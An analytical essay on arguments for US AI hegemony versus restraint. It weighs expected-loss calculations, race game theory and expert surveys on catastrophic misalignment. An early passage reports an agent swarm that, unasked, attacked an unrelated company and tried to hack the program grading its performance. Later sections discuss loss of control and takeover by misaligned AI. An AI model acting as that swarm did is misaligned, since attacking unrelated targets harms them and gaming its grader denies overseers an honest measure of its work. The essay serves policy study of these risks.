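# Self-serving and deeply uncertain risk estimates in arguments for AI hegemony

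## The case for one nation's dominance in AI, and the estimates behind it

AI hegemony is one nation's lasting superiority in advanced artificial intelligence, large enough that other nations cannot effectively resist its will. A country would be an AI hegemon if no one could match its AI-designed drones and missile defences, and it could make any other government shut down its data centres. Some American officials, technology executives and writers argue that the United States should aim for that position, or for a lead that comes close to it. They think the alternatives carry a higher risk of runaway AI, great-power war (here, mainly direct conflict between the United States and China) or rule by the Chinese Communist Party. Their critics prefer restraint, in which no nation tries to dominate and governments and companies share the development of AI, pace it or negotiate over it.

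Few advocates use the word "hegemony" in public. They tend to write of a "lead", an "advantage" or "winning", terms that cover rather different ambitions. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the strategy, reports in *The Hopium Wars* that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

### The basic terms

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A superintelligent system could, for example, do better research than the whole staff of a national weapons laboratory and also argue better than the country's best diplomats. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They think the step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because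 AGI could itself do AI research. Each generation of systems would help build a better one, a loop that researchers call an intelligence explosion.

A decisive strategic advantage is a technological lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the 1991 Gulf War as a partial example in his essay series Situational Awareness (June 2024). Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though, and taking control of the world would require overcoming other countries' nuclear arsenals. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would make this possible, for instance through sensors that find the quietest submarines and mouse-sized drones that sabotage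 missiles on the ground. Hegemony is lasting dominance, whereas a country might hold a decisive strategic advantage briefly and let it lapse.

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals its developers and users did not intend, and it is catastrophic if humans permanently lose control. A mild case came in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody had asked the agents to attack their targets, which were unrelated to their task. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their performance. No one was hurt, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with no worse aims could do catastrophic damage.

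### Four statements of the case

Aschenbrenner's case starts with the danger that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order or join a coup, but a ruler with superintelligence could replace them with obedient machines. Aschenbrenner wants democracy to survive because it leaves room to correct mistakes, and he does not claim to know that American values are correct. He considers a treaty too fragile, since a country that cheated for a few months might gain a permanent lead. He proposes instead an American-led coalition with a lead of about two years, part of which it could use for safety work. Once its victory was certain, the coalition would offer China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for nonproliferation and safety rules.

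Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which the political analyst Anders Corr quotes at length in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* (2025). Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to inherently favour democracy, so he thought democracies would have to secure that result themselves. The coalition would control the supply of chips, deny them to adversaries and build "robust military superiority (the stick)". It would also offer a share of AI's benefits to every country that supported it (the carrot), until its worst adversaries were isolated and better off taking the same bargain. Amodei acknowledged that the advantage might be only temporary.

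The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, with "Winning the Race" in the title. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the plan's central demand: "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". The plan also promotes exports of American AI technology, so that other countries build on American chips and models. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Neither statement defines how large a lead would count as a win, or how long it would have to last.

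By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. His plan would keep the American lead in place. The education writer Stefan Bauschard (2026) notes in *The Race to What?* that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that Amodei also backed limits on chip sales to China and stronger protection against model theft. In November Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His proposal thus combines the pacing and talks found in arguments for restraint with the protected American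 lead found in the case for dominance.

### What has to be true

The case depends on four claims about the world:

1. Superintelligence, or something near it, is feasible soon.
2. Whoever builds it first gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A rival is seeking that advantage, or soon will.
4. One nation's lead makes the world safer from misalignment and from war.

The evidence on timing has moved towards the advocates, but estimates still vary widely. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AGI within a decade. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, is based on the expectation that "transformative" AI will have arrived by 2028. The date matters because a lead of a year or two is a large advantage if superintelligence is three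 years away, but China has ample time to close the gap if it is twenty years away.

The case for dominance depends most on the claim of decisive advantage, which is also its least supported claim. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, and that a few months might be enough. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that nuclear powers could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect espionage to wipe out any lead. Bauschard points out that a better model does not produce drones until someone has found the minerals, built the factories and trained the units that will fly them. If the sceptics are right, the case for dominance loses much of its urgency. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that without a decisive advantage the winner could not dominate the other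 nations, at least if they acted jointly, and that those nations might eventually catch up.

China's aims are also in dispute. Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should assume an all-out Chinese effort, because he expects Beijing to recognize the danger of falling behind as AI capability leaps, company valuations soar and huge new computing clusters are built. He does not claim to know the Communist Party's intentions, but he fears a Chinese victory because of the party's record of repression. Anthropic calls the party "highly motivated" to lead in AI and cites the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and semiconductors. Rendall and colleagues find that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Anthropic and Rendall may both be right, since a government can want a leading AI industry without racing to build superintelligence.

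Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the reasoning of those who favor racing as a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these payoffs matters, not their exact values. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 0), although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this model because they think it leaves out the added danger that a race creates for the winner and treats China's choice as fixed when American conduct can change it.

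The remaining claim is that a lead brings safety, and Anthropic gives a plausible mechanism for it. When Chinese developers are close behind, American companies feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic thinks tighter policy could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would ease the pressure. Aschenbrenner imagines a leader "cashing in" part of its lead, say by pausing for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that its systems are under control.

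ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind the United States. A six-month pause would use up nearly all of that lead if Chinese developers kept their speed. ChinaTalk's analysis suggests they would slow down too, because they learn so much from American models; without that help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) prefers to measure the lead in computing power. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much as China, and he too thinks it has room to slow down. It is harder to establish whether a leader with that room would choose caution. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is some evidence that a leader would, but it is a company's account of itself and concerns rivalry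 between firms rather than nations.

The advocates expect a rival with no hope of winning to come to terms rather than fight. But before its position becomes hopeless, a rival that is falling behind has a motive for preventive war, an attack meant to stop an adversary from becoming stronger later. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window", and that Beijing might move against Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects while it still could. Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous", at least at first. A lead might therefore make war less likely once it is secure but more likely while the leader is building it, and the advocates' conclusion depends on which effect is larger.

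### Good for the nation, or good for the world

A policy can serve the United States and harm everyone else, so the case for racing needs a standard to judge it by. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish between self-interest, by which a nation should race if racing leaves it better off, and a more demanding cosmopolitan moral standard. Under the second, a nation should race only if its victory would be much better for the world, for instance because a democracy is less likely to abuse a decisive advantage.

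Catastrophic misalignment is bad by both the national and the global standard, because it would spare no one. The standards differ on who rules. An American planner may count American hegemony as a clear gain over Chinese hegemony. An Indonesian or a Brazilian might also prefer it, but still object that a foreign power would have the final say over their country in either case. When Aschenbrenner writes that "the free world must prevail", he appeals to both standards at once, but a reader can accept the national argument without accepting the global one.

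### Risk, disagreement and deep uncertainty

Deep uncertainty is a state in which informed people cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal model or the value of the outcomes. Risk in the narrow sense means that everyone knows the possible results and the chance of each, as with the roll of a fair die. Anyone who doubts the figure of one in six can roll the die a thousand times. Two surgeons who put a patient's chance of surviving an operation at 70 and 90 per cent disagree about a probability, but they agree on how the operation works and what counts as survival, and the records of similar patients would bring their estimates closer together.

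Most of the case for AI hegemony falls under deep uncertainty. Nobody has ever built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and a survey of 2,778 experts measures only what they believe. Analysts also disagree about the causal model, with some thinking a large lead would calm a rival and others thinking it would provoke one. And people in Washington, Beijing and Jakarta will value a world under American direction differently.

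Some parts of the case are firmer than this. Analysts can estimate chip production, for example. Anthropic cites a forecast that the Chinese firm Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026. The dispute over timing may also shrink to ordinary disagreement as systems improve. It is harder to estimate from such numbers how much power a country would have over other states. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. OpenAI, in a paper on international security, acknowledges "substantial uncertainty both in AI progress and in its geopolitical impact".

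Amodei thinks it is a mistake to treat AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how carefully people build and govern the technology. That seems right, and it makes the risk harder to estimate. A forecaster must then predict the behaviour of companies and governments as well as machines, and must do so separately for a world where one nation seeks dominance and a world where none does.

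The first of critics' two objections to the estimates is that they benefit the people who supply them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI, told the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI in an essay that opposed safety regulation. Transformer grants that some advocates believe what they say, while others want government contracts, looser rules or returns on their investments.

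The other charge is that the estimates are too uncertain to support the conclusions drawn from them, whoever makes them. Bauschard accepts that the United States must keep up with China but still finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". The two charges need separate tests, because an executive with a fortune at stake may still be right about China, while even scholars with nothing to gain may be guessing when they give a number. Both tests apply to the critics too, because their warning that a race would bring war or loss of control is also a forecast about machines that do not yet exist.

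## How the risks are weighed, and which numbers decide the result

Anyone choosing between AI hegemony and restraint has to compare several possible disasters at once. One common method is to work out the expected loss of each policy: multiply the cost of every bad outcome by its probability, then add up the results. This is an expected-value calculation with costs in place of values, so the lower total is better. For the outcomes at the centre of this debate, the sum is:

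L = mM + wW + rR + hH

Capital letters stand for costs and small letters for probabilities. M and m refer to catastrophic misalignment, W and w to great-power war, R and r to a rival's dominance, and H and h to one's own nation's hegemony. H counts as a cost because even a well-meaning hegemon would have power over people who never agreed to it. Someone who sees no harm in that can set H to zero, and someone who would welcome it can make H negative.

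### A worked example

The numbers below are only illustrative. An analyst scores the severity of the outcomes at 100, 20, 40 and 10, and estimates how likely each outcome is under each policy.

| Outcome | Cost | Probability under dominance | Loss | Probability under restraint | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misalignment | 100 | 8% | 8.0 | 12% | 12.0 |
| Great-power war | 20 | 5% | 1.0 | 8% | 1.6 |
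| A rival's dominance | 40 | 3% | 1.2 | 10% | 4.0 |
| One's own nation's hegemony | 10 | 60% | 6.0 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 16.2 | | 18.6 |

Dominance wins by 2.4. A colleague who thinks the pursuit of dominance makes misalignment more likely might swap the two values of m and keep every other figure. The losses would then be 20.2 for dominance and 14.6 for restraint, so restraint would win. Both analysts put the chance of a catastrophe at around one in ten and disagree only about which policy raises it.

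A general estimate of doom therefore doesn't determine which policy is better. If a pessimist adds 20 percentage points to m under both policies, the losses rise to 36.2 for dominance and 38.6 for restraint, and dominance is still better by 2.4. The result depends on how much each policy changes the probabilities. Leaving misalignment aside, the loss in this example is 8.2 under dominance and 6.6 under restraint, so dominance is better only if its m is more than 1.6 percentage points lower than restraint's. Nobody can estimate to within 1.6 points the chance of losing control of a machine that does not yet exist.

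The other figures can also change which policy has the lower loss, though some would have to change a lot. The probability of war under dominance would have to rise from 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent for restraint to have the lower loss. A smaller change in H, the cost of hegemony, is enough, because hegemony is so much more likely under dominance than under restraint. An Indonesian who sets H at 20 gets losses of 22.2 for dominance and 19.6 for restraint. An American planner who sets H at zero gets 10.2 and 17.6, and by a purely national standard could rationally accept a policy that raised m by up to 3.4 points, even though this would make a catastrophe for everyone more likely.

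Because the formula sums over outcomes, it may count the same harm twice when they overlap, as when a war leads to a rival's dominance. It also omits two of the five catastrophic risks that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. In one, rapid disruptions weaken institutions until society collapses. In the other, people gradually hand over power to AI systems that do just what their users ask. An analyst can add terms for these two risks, but solving alignment would not remove them.

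The probabilities must cover the years when a country is still seeking its lead as well as the period after it has succeeded. An estimate that begins with a secure American hegemony leaves out both the uncertain period before AGI and the race itself, which the papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider as possible sources of the greatest dangers.

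### Hegseth's comparison

Officials seldom give figures of this kind. On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memoranda setting a "wartime-speed" agenda for AI, as Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) calls it. The strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, opens with the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*).

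In terms of the formula, Hegseth claims that delay would add more to the expected loss through w and r than haste would add through m. He may be right, but his sentence contains no probabilities or estimates of loss that anyone could check. He also doesn't make clear which risks he means. The surrounding sentences are about how quickly the armed forces learn and adopt new tools. If "imperfect alignment" means a planning program that sometimes gives bad advice, commanders can withdraw it, and speed may well be worth the occasional bad advice. If it means a superintelligence that humans cannot switch off, M is vastly larger and his claim needs far stronger support.

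The preference for speed continued after that memorandum. In June, President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI that Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes as a decisive shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed of adoption.

### Whether a lead makes misalignment less likely

Aschenbrenner argues for a lower m because a country with a comfortable lead can spend some of it on safety. Advocates of racing also argue that safety researchers need advanced models to study, because a method that controls a weak model may fail on a stronger one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this argument before they answer it. Advanced models might also do some of the research themselves. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, but disbanded the team responsible in 2024. If safety research depends on the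 most capable models, slowing their development also slows the research, and restraint gains little time.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply with a simple calculation. If racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of AI is available for half as long before a stronger one replaces it, so researchers get half as much safety work out of each generation. I see no flaw in this reply if restraint only slows development, since the slower developer gets the same models and more time with each.

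Competition also gives developers a reason to move people and computing power from safety to capabilities.

Their other objection is that a country that has staked its security on staying ahead in AI may feel unable to stop. They borrow a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as AI stays below the highest level of capability that its developers can handle. Much safety research consists of tests for whether a model is near that limit. If an audit finds that a new model has a hidden goal, the finding helps only if the developer can hold the model back.

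Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential mathematical model of such a race in 2016. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organization RAND, describe its main ingredients: the research capability of each team, the enmity between teams and their uncertainty about one another. These affect how much safety the teams choose, and therefore the chance of disaster. A simplified version with two teams that know each other's capabilities shows how this can work:

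1. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. This is also the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins.
2. Safety takes time, so a team's speed is its capability minus s. The faster team wins. The leader's capability is greater than the follower's by an amount d.
3. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if its rival wins safely. Here e is enmity. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.
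4. A follower that stays behind can expect (1 − e)s, where s is the leader's safety. If it cuts its own safety to just below s − d, it overtakes the leader and can expect almost s − d. Overtaking pays if s is greater than d/e.
5. To stay in front, the leader must therefore lower its safety to d/e. If d/e is 1 or more, it can be completely safe and still win.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the winning AI has a 30 per cent chance of being safe. Doubling the lead to 0.6 raises that chance to 60 per cent, as Aschenbrenner would expect. Halving the enmity to 0.5 has the same effect, which supports the advocates of restraint. If a policy doubles both the lead and the enmity, m doesn't change. The method of getting ahead therefore matters. Limits on chip sales can increase a lead without hurrying American developers, but they may also increase Chinese enmity.

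In the simplified model, the leader uses its whole advantage for safety because it gains nothing from winning with an unsafe machine. This assumption is generous to the leader, since a government that thinks misalignment unlikely would have little reason to do the same. Rendall and colleagues raise this objection against Aschenbrenner, who assumed that Washington would make safety an important goal. They find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned, and Hegseth's statement fits that reading. Abraham and colleagues object separately that the 2016 model does not account for the incentives behind the players' decisions to invest.

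### If the advantage is decisive, so is the danger

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the belief that AI would give a country a decisive advantage undermines the case for racing to build it. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten the country that built it, if that country lost control. They think loss of control would also be more likely, because an advantage is decisive only if rivals cannot catch up or intervene in time, which suggests very rapid improvement. At that speed, a method of control might fail before researchers could develop another.

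The argument for a higher M is largely sound. Someone who sets R at 40 because superintelligence could overpower China cannot also set M low because the American army could contain a runaway system. This may not hold if the advantage depends on factories and weapons that an escaped system would not control at first. But a higher M does not show which policy is safer. In the worked example, doubling M to 200 increases dominance's margin from 2.4 to 6.4, but with the values of m swapped, it increases restraint's margin from 5.6 to 9.6.

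The argument about likelihood could change the verdict, but rapid improvement in AI counts against dominance only if restraint would slow or prevent it. If AI improves explosively whoever builds it, m is high under both policies. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that a country might pull ahead gradually, but they consider this less likely because rivals would see the danger early and much of the know-how would spread.

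Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a decisive advantage requires some group of people to remain in control of the AI. A higher risk of losing control therefore also lowers the chance of hegemony. In the worked example, moving 5 of the 60 percentage points from h to m raises the loss from dominance to 20.7, which makes restraint the better option.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government would choose to build superintelligence despite the danger. The United States estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds the system, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. A Chinese system would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which the US government considers equally bad, so it prefers the 10 per cent risk. Suppose instead that M is 100 and R is 40, as above, and that China would also have a 10 per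 cent chance of losing control. The expected loss is then 10 from building and 9.2 from holding back, so the government would narrowly prefer to hold back.

People have ranked these two outcomes very differently. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity with an atomic test. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might reason like those who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War, and accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

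### When a race is a prisoner's dilemma

The probabilities in the worked example depend on implicit assumptions about the rival's decisions. The value of m under restraint depends heavily on whether China also holds back. Advocates often argue that if America does not build superintelligence, someone worse will. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also traces this argument to the prisoner's dilemma.

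Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs of that game in three steps. Each number in the table is what one country receives.

| Payoffs | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| After doubting that the winner gains a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Racing alone is no better than mutual restraint |
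| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

Making a mutual race more dangerous does not by itself end the prisoner's dilemma, because each country still prefers racing alone to mutual restraint. If that preference reverses, the game becomes a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to hold back if the other does but race if the other races. The payoffs come from judgement rather than measurement, so an advocate who is confident of a decisive advantage can set the payoff for racing alone back to 4 and raise it further.

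The size of the payoffs starts to matter when a country is unsure whether its rival will hold back. Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p. With the final payoffs, holding back gives an average of 5p, while racing gives 3p + (1 − p). Holding back is better if p is more than one third. Katzke and Futerman use payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With their payoffs, holding back is better if p is more than one ninth. A shorter version of their argument, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), concludes that states will tolerate less reliable verification if they consider a race more dangerous. The arithmetic supports this, provided states prefer mutual restraint to winning.

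The right choice is less clear for a country whose rival will race regardless. Much of the danger would then exist anyway, and joining the race would at least reduce the chance of the rival's dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not take a position on that case, which they consider unrealistic. They saw no race to AGI under way in 2025, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open for others to use. In the simplified race model, though, a second racer does add danger, because the follower's threat to overtake forces the leader to cut safety. A follower that gave up would therefore make the AI safer, but its rival would win.

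Abraham and colleagues use a different model, in which two countries each choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives a payoff A, while the other receives B from adopting the technology later. If the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risks of haste, the countries are more likely to accelerate. If the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

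A small example shows why. Let A be 10 and B be 4, and suppose that a country that accelerates alone is sure to be first, while two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances. Each can expect 7 if both keep to the baseline. Haste by the winner imposes a cost on both countries:

- **If the cost is 2,** a country that accelerates alone gets 8, which is better than 7. Both therefore accelerate and end up with 5 each, as in a prisoner's dilemma.
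- **If the cost is 4,** accelerating alone brings only 6, so each country would rather hold back if the other does. If the other accelerates, however, it gets 3 by doing the same and nothing by holding back. This is a stag hunt.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, similarly finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

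Abraham and colleagues assume that someone will develop AGI, which rules out an agreement not to build it, and that both countries view the risks the same way. These assumptions limit what they can show about restraint. If, in the small example, Washington put the harm from haste at 2 and Beijing put it at 4, Washington would accelerate whatever Beijing did. Beijing would accelerate too if it expected this, so the government less worried about misalignment would set the pace for both.

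## Estimates of catastrophic misalignment

A government that wants to estimate m, the probability of catastrophic misalignment, has no past cases to count, so it must rely on judgement. Researchers collect judgements in surveys and in forecasting tournaments, where participants argue with one another and compete for accuracy. Some analysts instead divide the catastrophe into steps, estimate the chance of each step given the ones before it, and multiply the results. Among groups that have thought hard about the subject, typical estimates of the chance of a disaster on this scale by 2100 range from 0.12 per cent to 25 per cent.

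### Recent surveys

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting political and economic events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the panel's ninth round, from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent, and the median member of the public 35 per cent.

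These figures include events far less severe than extinction, such as a badly designed program bringing down a power grid in winter and killing 50 people, or a cyberattack doing $100 billion in damage. The forecasters named cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as the most likely causes.

LEAP also asked about a far worse outcome, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. The experts' median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 is 2 per cent if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and 10 per cent if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Both optimists and pessimists explained that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

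The eight-point gap is twice the difference in m that the worked example assumed between dominance and restraint, but it would be a mistake to put it straight into the formula. The forecasts cover more than misalignment, since a terrorist with an AI-designed virus could also kill a tenth of humanity. They also leave out a loss of control in which most people survive. And progress may be rapid in one world and slow in another because of how easy the science turned out to be, whatever policy governments chose.

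Much higher figures came from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. In February its organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25 per cent and a mean of 34 per cent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. The question does not mention AI, so respondents could include risks such as nuclear war or a pandemic. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. One would not apply the word to a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if no humans of today's kind were left.

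Of the same 59 people, 43 wanted their field to put more effort into preventing humans from using AI to take over, for instance by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the 59 leaned slightly towards putting less effort into preventing takeover by misaligned AI. They were asked where extra effort would help most, so their answers don't show which danger they considered larger. But the answers do suggest that someone can have a high m without having a low estimate of the harm a human hegemon could do.

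For its latest survey, published in September 2026, the research group AI Impacts collected answers from a much larger sample in December 2024. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published in six leading venues, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. The group asked how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent.

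Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that in 2023 the same question had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent among 1,321 researchers. The middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. The mean rose by only about two points in the year that the median doubled. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when a few respondents change their minds. Portfolio reports that 51 per cent of researchers answered 10 per cent or more across three versions of the question in the latest survey. If two in every hundred had answered 5 instead of 10, the combined median would have fallen below 10.

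The estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) extend only five years, to late 2030. In late 2025, a panel of 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause catastrophic harm in that period, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy or privacy. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. The panel put the chance at 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities in AI systems and 16.6 per cent for competition between developers or states, assuming organisations and governments took no further precautions.

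Those numbers are hard to reconcile with LEAP's. LEAP's experts gave a 62 per cent chance of a major harm event by 2050 and, if one happens, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Together these imply a roughly 16 per cent chance by 2031 of an event that might kill only 50 people. LEAP reports medians, while Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few high answers can pull up. Their panel could also count intangible damage. Even so, the two panels, questioned within about eight months of each other, seem to have expected very different near futures.

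The Delphi study's second scenario, in which companies and governments adopt practical precautions, may be its most useful part for choosing between dominance and restraint. In that scenario, the estimate for competition falls to 10 per cent or less, but the estimate for the centralization of power stays above 10 per cent. The panel apparently thought it easier to make a race safer than to stop a few people or organisations from gaining too much power.

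### The 2022 tournament and its track record

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over several months they made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, so for those questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say.

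The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. The median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among 29 AI experts and 0.38 per cent among 88 superforecasters. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12 and 2.13 per cent. In 2026, LEAP's experts answered almost the same question about catastrophe with 2 per cent for slow progress and 10 per cent for rapid progress. The experts' figure has therefore not risen in four years, despite advances in AI, though the two panels had different members.

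Some participants doubted the experts' expertise. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, who noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he had contact with only a small fraction of the 169 participants.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across that result and three tests of language models, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters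 9.7 per cent.

Over all 38 questions, which covered climate technology and weapons as well as AI, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters from either group failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so the results give little reason to trust the more worried group more. But a superforecaster who gave extinction a low probability because he expected slow AI progress now has a reason to raise it, since that expectation was mistaken.

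The institute later tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants, divided into a "concerned" group of experts and a "skeptical" group made up mainly of superforecasters. The concerned group gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, more than 160 times the skeptical group's 0.12 per cent. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report that much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. If so, further facts about AI would resolve only part of the disagreement.

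### Who answers, and which question

The main results are answers to different questions, as this comparison shows.

| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, 2026 | AI experts | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid progress) |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | 59 people who work on such risks | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
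| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | 5% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% |

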